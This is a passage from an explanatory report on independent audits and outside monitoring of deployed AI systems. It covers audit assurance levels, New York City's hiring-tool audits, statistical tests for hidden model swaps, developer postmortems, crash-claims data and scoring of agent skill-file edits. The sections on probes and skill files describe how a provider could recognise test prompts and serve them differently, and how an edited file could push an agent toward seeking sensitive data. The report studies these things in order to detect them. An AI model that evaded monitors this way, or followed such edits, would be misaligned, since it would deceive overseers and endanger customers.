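| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying hard to cheat |

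An auditor at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss deliberate fraud. The third level should catch most concealment. The fourth borrows from arms control verification, where each side assumes that the other may cheat.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels possibly several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026 with some investment. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. The last two rows of the table therefore describe what the designers expect such audits to achieve, which nobody has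 yet tested.

Whether AAL-1 counts as an audit is also debatable. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not qualify under some standards in other fields, because the auditor relies so heavily on what the company says. They include it because it still provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment. Including it seems right as long as the level appears next to the audit's conclusion, since a bank that reads only "independently audited" might assume something closer to AAL-3.

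The scheme covers developers but not companies that only deploy other people's models. The bank could learn from an audit at any of the four levels that the developer tests its models properly, but the audit would not cover the bank's harness, instructions or customers. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company building on a model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. Ideally the bank would have both audits, but it would still need its own measurements to learn how often the agent fails.

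### When a finding should lapse

A certificate normally lasts until a set date, but the developer can change the system before then. If a developer makes important changes at unpredictable times, averaging one every two months, the chance that it has made none six months after the audit is e⁻³, or about 5%. An annual certificate would then describe an older version of the system for most of the year.

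Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions under which it holds, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would automatically drop to a lower status until an auditor has reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already have versions of this rule. For example, an airline or manufacturer has to apply for an amended approval if its organisation changes so that it no longer meets the requirements.

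One proposal is to supplement automated monitoring with a review of a company's safety culture and incident procedures once or twice a year, and again after a new release or a serious incident.

It is hard to decide which changes to a model should end its certificate's validity. The certificate for an OpenAI model would lapse almost immediately if every new configuration identifier counted, perhaps because of a change that made no difference to behaviour. But if only announced releases counted, the certificate would have remained valid after the update that made GPT-4o so agreeable. Accountants have thresholds for which errors in a company's accounts are material, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have not yet agreed on an equivalent. Until they do, the bank can at least ask for a list of changes since the audit and judge which ones matter.

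Readers also need to know how the auditor worked. In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed that every evaluation come with a short structured document, the audit card, stating who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, the access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the findings. They found that most existing evaluation reports left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and the auditors' level of access to the model. For example, knowing that Apollo Research had three days with Astra gives readers reason to put less weight on its finding that the model rarely falsified data. An audit card cannot make a weak audit stronger, but it would help a bank tell weak audits from strong ones without reading 200 pages.

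### New York City's hiring audits

The proposals for frontier developers have little history, so New York City's audits of hiring software provide more evidence about how audits of automated systems work in practice. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, made the city the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

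In principle, these audits have something that a system card lacks, because the auditor can use the tool's real decisions about real applicants. The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the women's impact ratio is

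0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

A ratio from so few applicants is imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the tool might be treating women much worse than men or slightly better. That interval also assumes that the auditor knows the sex of every applicant, and many applicants do not give it. Suppose a group has n applicants and s of them advance, and there are x more applicants whose group nobody recorded. If all x belonged to this group, its selection rate would be somewhere in the range

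s / (n + x) ≤ rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x).

Gerchick and colleagues used this formula to calculate how much missing data could change the published ratios. The table applies it to their example, adding 50 applicants of unknown sex, and then uses a separate example to show the effect pooling can have.

| Case | Men who advance | Women who advance | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete data | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
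| 50 unknown, all women, none advance | 50 of 100 | 40 of 150 | 0.53 |
| 50 unknown, all women, all advance | 50 of 100 | 90 of 150 | 1.20 |
| One employer alone | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Other employers with the same tool | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| All of these employers pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

With a fifth of the data missing, the women's ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.20. At the top of that range, women would have the highest selection rate and the men's ratio would be 0.83. Both extremes are unlikely, since the missing applicants will rarely all belong to one group and all get the same result. But if an auditor reports 0.80 without a range, readers can't tell how uncertain the figure is.

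The city's rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. In the table, an employer that advances women at 60% of the men's rate can report a pooled ratio of 0.96. Pooling can also produce a disparity where neither employer has one. Suppose one employer has 100 male and 900 female applicants and advances 10% of each group, while another has 900 male and 100 female applicants and advances 50% of each. Each employer's ratio is 1, but when the data are pooled, 460 of 1,000 men and 140 of 1,000 women advance, a ratio of 0.30.

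Some tools give each candidate a score without deciding who advances. For these, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, and 75 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

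When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit in which the auditor had used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores. Random scores produce similar rates for every large group whatever the tool does, so the result provides no information about the tool.

### How few audits there were

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, was the first large study of the law's effects. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The employers were chosen at random from a list made up mainly of those that had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

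Some of that 95% of employers may have been complying with the law, because the city's rules apply only if an employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is withholding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The replies also revealed two audits that the students had missed.

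As with behaviour after release, readers can therefore infer little from silence alone. But some evidence suggests that bad results stay hidden. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with low ratios, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

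The incentives would explain this. A violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a discrimination case worth much more. An employer whose audit goes badly may be safer withholding the result and risking a fine.

### What the published audits contained

By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They had reports for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry survey, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all of that software falls under the law. Two of the six researchers work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the work.

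They found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This can be consistent with the earlier finding of only nine low ratios in 386, which counted individual ratios rather than audits. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, a report with 30 ratios (the average in the earlier study) would have a 50% chance of including at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence against an employer, especially if it concerns a small group, so readers need to see the number of applicants behind each figure.

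In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Where the reports gave enough information to apply the formula above, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. When the researchers assumed that applicants with missing data had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%. The lower figure is probably the better guide, but it still puts many apparently clean results in doubt.

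Three quarters of the reports used data from real hiring, but because data was pooled across employers, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue had many identical figures, probably because they shared the same analysis. This may be legal, but a job applicant who reads such a report learns about the tool's average effect across companies and perhaps nothing about the company that posted it.

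The yearly requirement also did little to create a continuous record. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. Employers sometimes posted the new report at the old address, which erased the earlier one. Many reports also gave no version number for the tool, so a reader who saw a ratio change between years couldn't tell whether the software had changed or only the applicants. One auditor gave verdicts on whether a tool had "passed", even where most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published report in which that auditor gave a failing verdict.

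The law made only the calculation step of the scoring pipeline independent. The city chose the statistic, the employer decided whether its tool was covered, and the employer or its vendor supplied the data. The employer could also break the law by withholding the result, with little risk of detection. Wright and colleagues add that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. Because these auditors often lacked the inside access that is supposed to distinguish an audit from an outside test, their record is weak evidence of what an auditor with AAL-2 access could achieve. It is stronger evidence that hiring an independent auditor achieves little when the audited party controls the steps before and after the audit.

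### Checking the checkers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement system ineffective. The department had found one case of non-compliance in the 32 posted audits it examined. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues in the same audits.

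The 17 are potential issues, and some employers may account for more than one, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 employers broke the law. But if all 17 are real, the department found at most one of them. The law firm DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. The problem was partly procedural, which is easier to fix than a lack of legal power.

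The department also waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. Applicants who do not know that a tool rejected them also have no reason to call. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action as of early 2025.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI would gain business from stronger enforcement, because it conducts these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. A legal note from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also describes significant gaps in enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a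 study of how such tools affect employees.

### The allegations against Delve

The hiring audits were public, so outsiders could compare them and notice identical figures. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only with customers and prospective customers, who rarely see more than one at a time from the same auditor. The allegations against Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, show why being able to compare reports matters.

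In March 2026 an anonymous former customer, writing on Substack as DeepDelver, accused Delve of fabricating evidence for its customers' audits. *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (Blasting News, 2026) summarises the claims. Delve allegedly invented records of board meetings, tests and procedures that never took place, and some reports allegedly carried auditors' signatures filled in beforehand. The former customer also claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had nearly identical text, differing only in the customer's name, logo and signature.

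Delve denies wrongdoing and says the accusations are misleading and contain numerous inaccuracies. It says it does not issue reports. It says it provides software that collects information for independent, accredited auditors chosen by its customers, and templates to help customers document their procedures. Blasting News also reports that Delve removed the button for booking a demo from its website, and that its investor Insight Partners took down an article praising the company. Both steps would make sense in a public dispute, whether or not the accusations are true.

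These remain allegations. Neither Blasting News nor Mondaq reports a finding by a court, regulator or accounting body, and Mondaq described the situation as still unfolding. The Mondaq commentary also says such practices are probably not the norm among SOC 2 auditors, but that nobody can tell how common they are.

Similar wording would not prove fraud by itself, because auditors reuse standard language and Delve's templates could account for some of the rest. It matters more whether the reports also gave the same descriptions of different companies' systems and the same test results. Mondaq's commentary suggests being curious when dozens or hundreds of organisations all report zero incidents. If each of 494 companies had a 1% chance of an incident worth reporting, the chance that none would report one is 0.99⁴⁹⁴, or about 0.7%.

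A bank with a single report cannot do this calculation, and a forged report may look exactly like a real one. The bank can contact the auditor directly, confirm that the auditor holds a licence, and ask what was tested and which exceptions came up, which an auditor who did the work should be able to answer. A public register of AI audits would let anyone look for suspicious repetition. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a register for hiring audits that keeps earlier versions.

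### Records, interviews and processes

Despite this record, an auditor with good access can answer some questions that can't be answered from outside scores, including several that system cards and benchmarks leave open. With access to Anthropic's internal logs, for example, an auditor could regrade a sample of completions and find out how many cases of misbehaviour the company's monitor missed. At AAL-2, an auditor would look for selective reporting like Meta's before the launch of Llama 4, repeat some of the developer's tests and check that the model under audit is the one customers use.

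Interviews can show whether staff follow the written rules. For example, a developer may require the safety team to approve each release and have a record of every approval, but staff might tell an auditor that the approvals arrive an hour before launch and that nobody has ever refused one. A score computed from the model's behaviour would not reflect this weak review until a bad release got through. Staff may also withhold problems out of loyalty or fear of losing their jobs, so an auditor should compare what they say with meeting notes and incident reports. The highest assurance levels add protection and rewards for whistleblowers.

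An auditor can also judge a process before it is needed. Suppose the bank's agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster on a Saturday night. The bank needs to know who would get the alert, whether that person could stop the agent, and how long it would take. These arrangements may never have been tested, even if the agent has an excellent record, but an auditor can ask for a drill.

If the developer refuses to hand over records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst, as financial auditors may do under existing standards. The auditor must therefore be willing to offend a company that may be paying for the audit.

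Few AI audits go this far yet. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors had the same access as ordinary users and concentrated on what models could do, paying comparatively little attention to how companies manage risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at AAL-1. The bank should therefore ask which records the auditor read and which staff they interviewed. If the auditor read no records and interviewed no staff, the bank should treat the audit as an outside test on a particular date.

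## Continuous measurement of deployed systems from outside

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. Outsiders who want a continuous record have to build one from what is publicly visible of the system. Four kinds of material are available, but each lacks something needed to calculate how often the system fails.

| What an outsider can observe | What is missing |
|---|---|
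| Answers from a public interface | The outsider chose the prompts, so a failure rate applies to those prompts and not to customers' requests |
| Public outputs, such as shared conversations or published code | People share striking outputs more than dull ones, and nobody outside knows how many stayed private |
| User complaints | Users overlook many failures, news coverage prompts more reports, and only the company knows how many people used the system |
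| Reports that the law requires | The count depends on the reporting threshold and often comes without any measure of use |

Outsiders often cannot calculate how frequently a problem occurs because they do not know how much a system is used. If complaints about an agent double in a month while its use triples, the complaint rate has fallen by a third, but an outsider would see only the doubling. Probing a public interface avoids this problem because outsiders know exactly how many prompts they sent.

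### Testing whether a model has changed

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned repeated probing into a formal statistical test. It has six steps.

1. Fix a set of prompts. The researchers used 20 to 25, for example fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect reference answers. If the model's weights are public, the tester can run the model itself. For a closed model, the tester saves answers from the interface on a known date.
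3. Later, send the same prompts to the live interface with the same settings, and collect about ten answers to each.
4. Measure how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two samples.
5. Shuffle the two samples together many times and recompute the difference, to see how often chance alone produces one as large.
6. Report a change if that probability is below a threshold fixed in advance.

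Step 4 uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2S(P, Q)

P is the reference, Q is the live interface, and S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. Suppose the model answers only "yes" or "no", and says "yes" 80% of the time in the reference and 60% of the time now. Two reference answers then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two live answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and a reference answer matches a live one with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. So D = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If nothing had changed, D would be 0 apart from sampling noise.

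In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. The alterations were watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (one provider's interface to one model) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. At the test's 1% significance threshold, fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers tested, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses his connection to the company, and the code is public.

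*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to agents. It puts an agent in situations where it must choose among tools, and compares how often the agent picks each one. A bank could use this to notice that an agent had started sending transfers in situations where it used to ask a question first.

Each of the Llama audits cost less than a dollar, but hourly checks on many endpoints would be expensive. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost by looking for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first word every time. If two words are tied, its output varies between them, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie.

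The method sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers vary. It records 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts and later compares them with three new answers to each. On open models that the researchers had deliberately altered, it scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. A version of the 2024 test that scored 0.88 would cost $67 a year.

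The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of these changes occurred when the provider redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two others may reflect a similar swap, and the rest have no outside confirmation. The sample favoured cheap endpoints and included only those where the method worked, so eight in 53 is not an estimate for the whole market. In a larger survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found no usable prompt for about a fifth.

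### Telling substitution from ordinary variation

A very sensitive test also reacts to harmless changes. Providers of the same open model choose different temperatures, add their own default instructions or penalise repeated words, so honest providers can give noticeably different answers. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that the constant configuration changes they observed at OpenAI would defeat tests that treat any shift in answers as a new model.

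*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish ordinary variation from partial substitution, in which a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. A higher temperature makes the whole batch of answers somewhat less probable under the advertised model, whereas substitution adds a few very improbable answers. The method runs the advertised model locally to calculate how probable each answer is, finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still far less probable than expected at that temperature. It reports substitution if there are more of these than honest configurations normally produce.

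On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% per audit. When a substitute model answered about a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but failed completely in one. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, the method never detected it in ordinary-length answers, even with 400 requests. *API-TAIL* also reports that the 2024 test detected nothing once its threshold allowed for the same honest variation. The company adapted the 2024 test itself and built the substitution cases by mixing answers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

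At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, daily audits would produce about 25 false alarms a year. The method also requires a copy of the model's weights. The bank could use it on an open model rented from a hosting company, but with a closed model the bank can only compare today's answers with earlier ones.

### Change is not the same as harm

None of these tests shows whether a model has become worse. They could flag a change both when a developer introduces a dangerous flaw and when it fixes one. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks, and found that distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Sometimes the distance was large because both models were almost always wrong, but in different ways.

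To find out whether failures have become more common, a tester has to grade the answers, and this requires many more of them. Suppose the bank's agent used to fail on 1% of test requests, and the bank wants to notice if the rate rises to 2%. It takes one sample before and one after. The number of requests needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

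where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

So the bank needs about 4,600 graded answers in total. With only 200 in each sample, it would expect two failures before and four after, a difference that often arises by chance.

The required sample size grows quickly as failures become rarer. Detecting an increase from 0.01% to 0.02% takes about 235,000 requests in each sample. If the grader misses half of all failures, the measured rates fall to 0.5% and 1%, and the bank needs about 4,700 requests in each sample instead of 2,300.

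Regular testing requires a stricter threshold too. If the bank runs a separate test every week and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Lowering the weekly rate to 0.1% reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but increases the required sample size to about 5,000.

It therefore makes sense to run cheap change tests often, and a large graded test when one of them detects a change. The cheap tests can still miss an increase in harm, for instance if the change affects only long conversations and every probe is a single question.

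### Probes that a provider can recognise

A provider that identifies a tester's prompts might send them to the original model and everyone else's requests to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe another possibility, in which the provider tunes a new configuration to give the old answers to the expected probes. Repeating those probes would then not reveal the change. They suggest making probes resemble ordinary traffic and sending them from many accounts and locations.

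The cheaper methods are harder to disguise as ordinary use. Hourly one-word prompts at minimum temperature probably look unlike any normal customer's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to avoid recognisable patterns. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester needs only one answer to each prompt from the provider and compares it with about 100 from a local copy of the model. The test's queries can therefore look ordinary, but it too is unavailable for closed models.

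The provider could instead prove what it is running. Special hardware can sign each answer together with a record of the model and configuration that produced it, so any change would alter the record. Ristea and Mavroudis favour this approach when a provider might hide changes, but it needs expensive equipment and the provider's cooperation. Most providers have little reason to deceive a bank about its own agent. Accidental changes are a more common concern, and external probes are better suited to finding them.

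### Faults that users noticed first

Developers have far more data than outsiders, but they can still miss changes in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August.

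The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then increased the share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

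Anthropic gives several reasons for missing the faults. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so final scores hardly changed. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, which made them look like random variation.

Outside probes might have caught some of this, but not reliably. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, one or two of 200 independent requests would have reached a wrong server, compared with about 32 when the rate was 16%. However, the routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users who were active in the period had at least one misrouted message, so a tester using a single account could easily have seen nothing. On Google's cloud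 platform the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a tester there would almost certainly have missed it. The stray Thai characters would have been much easier to find, because a simple program can count them.

Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, but users reported quality problems again the following spring. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding agent to three product changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Internal use and evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Many employees were using builds that differed from the public one, and the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than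 an hour.

According to Anthropic, the model's API was unaffected, so a drift test on it would have shown no change while the product's users got worse results. To detect the decline, an outsider would have had to test the whole product, including sessions left idle. The changes also affected Anthropic's software kit for building agents. A bank using that kit might have had the problem, which it would have avoided by calling the API from its own harness.

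The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations found a 3% drop. A drop this small is hard to detect. If an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, detecting the change takes almost 3,800 tasks in each sample, according to the formula above.

Some users had better evidence than general impressions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's account, although Anthropic did not confirm all her claims. Her analysis shows that operators can use their own logs to compare tool calls over time, which most people who complain have no data to do. Her session files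 came from one source, however, and may not represent other people's work.

Complaints can also rise without a major fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent had got worse. The main product metrics did not immediately show a decline. After a week of full-time work, the team had found several small problems, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, but no large one. More people were using Codex, and their setups had become more complicated, which could account for some of the complaints.

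The investigation missed a fault that had been in the product since 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, according to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the user johnzfitch. He or she reported the fault on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. So it is useful evidence when a developer investigates and finds no large fault, but a specific complaint that others can reproduce should still count for more than a general increase in dissatisfaction.

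### Crashes and insurance claims

Automated driving has the longest record of outside measurement of any AI application. Unlike a poor answer from a chatbot, a crash usually causes physical damage and often involves a second driver who has reason to report it.

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. A crash can count if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies cannot exclude crashes because the system switched itself off just before impact. The regulator publishes the reports, but they do not include the number of miles driven. A company with 100 crashes in 100 million miles has five times as many crashes as one with 20 in 5 million miles, but a quarter of the crash rate. Companies also learn about more crashes, and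 so report more, when their cars automatically send them data. Changes to the reporting thresholds, such as those the regulator made in 2025, can alter the count even if driving stays the same.

Insurance claims allow a better comparison because insurers record how much driving they cover. Employees of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the reinsurer Swiss Re have written two studies together using claims data. The first, in 2023, covered 3.8 million driverless miles. The second, by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues in December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo's liability claims with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The human baseline came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles.

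| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 | 3.08 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 | 1.03 |

These are reductions of 88% and 92%. Two injury claims are very few, but if claims arrive independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true expected number runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, and even the upper end is 72% below the human figure.

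The calculation is possible because someone recorded both the claims and the miles. The claims are hard for Waymo to suppress because they come from people who want compensation. But the study is only partly independent. Waymo employees helped write it, and Waymo supplied its own mileage and decides where and in what conditions its cars drive. The researchers adjusted the human baseline for location, but this cannot remove every difference between a taxi's routes and a private driver's. Liability claims also leave out crashes for which nobody seeks compensation from Waymo.

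The figures provide little evidence about deaths. In the United States, about 1.26 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. At that rate, human drivers would cause roughly 0.3 deaths in 25.3 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive almost 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the national average. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles up to the end of September 2025, about half that distance. Mileage collected over several years also covers many software versions, so a good average does not guarantee that the latest version is equally safe.

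For the bank's agent, completed tasks could replace miles, and confirmed customer losses could replace claims. The bank has both numbers, but customers may not notice a wrong fee as readily as a dented car.

### Following changes in an agent's files

An agent's behaviour can change even if its model stays the same. Many agents read skill files, which are text files that describe how to do particular tasks. People or the agents themselves may edit these files, and one new line could lead a bank's agent to ask customers for their passwords.

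*Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (Leshin, Shah and Timmis, 2026) proposes scoring these edits automatically. The method uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method converts the old and new versions of a file, subtracts one list from the other, and compares the result with a direction learned from labelled examples. The score estimates whether the edit made the agent more or less likely to seek sensitive data, the only trait studied.

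Leshin and colleagues wrote altered versions of 63 public skill files, making 68 pairs. Their method correctly identified the direction of the change in 62 of the 68 pairs (91.2%), each time using a model fitted to the other pairs. All six errors had scores close to zero, which indicates uncertainty. A simple search for suspicious phrases got 63.2% of the pairs right, and GPT-5.4, asked directly, got all of them right. Leshin and colleagues argue that their method is still useful for frequent checks because it is fast and always gives the same score to the same edit. They acknowledge that a language model may be the better judge for a decision that the bank could not reverse.

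The test was easier than real monitoring would be. The researchers wrote every edit to clearly increase or decrease the trait, whereas most real edits have nothing to do with sensitive data. If one edit in 1,000 is dangerous and the method wrongly flags 9% of the harmless ones, the bank would get about 90 false alarms for each dangerous edit. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the study does not show how many dangerous edits that threshold would miss. The study also scored the text of the files without measuring what the agents did after the edits. When the researchers tried the system on one of their own agents, the highest-scoring edit let the agent connect to and set up other computers. This is a plausible edit to flag, but it is only one example.

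The method can work without giving an outsider the files. The agent's owner runs the embedding step on its own computer and sends the numbers to a trusted server, which calculates the score. The owner cannot simply invent a good score, but it can use fake files or leave out the ones it wants to hide. Leshin and colleagues intend the arrangement for organisations that already cooperate, so it would not cover an unwilling owner. They suggest adding cryptographic commitments to the full set of files later.

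### Agents inside companies

Most of these methods fail for an agent that works only inside a company. Suppose the bank has a second agent that reviews loan applications and sends recommendations to its staff. This agent has no public interface to probe, and its recommendations go into private files. An applicant who is unfairly refused may not know that an agent was involved, so even a complaint may not mention it.

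Customers can at least talk to the bank's account agent, so a consumer group could open accounts and send it test requests. But the group would see only its own accounts, and it could not safely test whether the agent sends other people's money to the wrong place. It also could not learn how many tasks the agent completes in a day.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep this information private. Logs contain customers' financial details, and a description of the agent's permissions could help a thief. Counts of tasks and confirmed failures would reveal much less than the logs and would still let an outsider calculate a failure rate. The outsider would also need a way to check that the bank had counted every failure, because there is no equivalent of the other driver who files an insurance claim after a car crash.

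## Reputation scores for individual agents

A reputation score is a number assigned to one agent and updated from records of its past actions or ratings by those who dealt with it. A bank could check the score of a supplier's agent before sending it customer data. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats reputation as a signal that predicts reliability, and distinguishes it from trust, which each party decides for itself based on the task. An agent's good record at translating letters may be irrelevant to whether a bank should trust it to move money.

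A reputation score can draw on real tasks and change after every action, so in principle it avoids the main weaknesses of benchmarks and certificates. But most of the schemes are new, and several are only proposals. A vendor's page about its own scheme is evidence of the scheme's design, but not of how well it works.

### An operator's own formula

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a post from Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives a complete formula. An operator runs the scheme on its own agents. The software rates each agent from 0 to 100 on five dimensions over its last 50 actions and combines the ratings:

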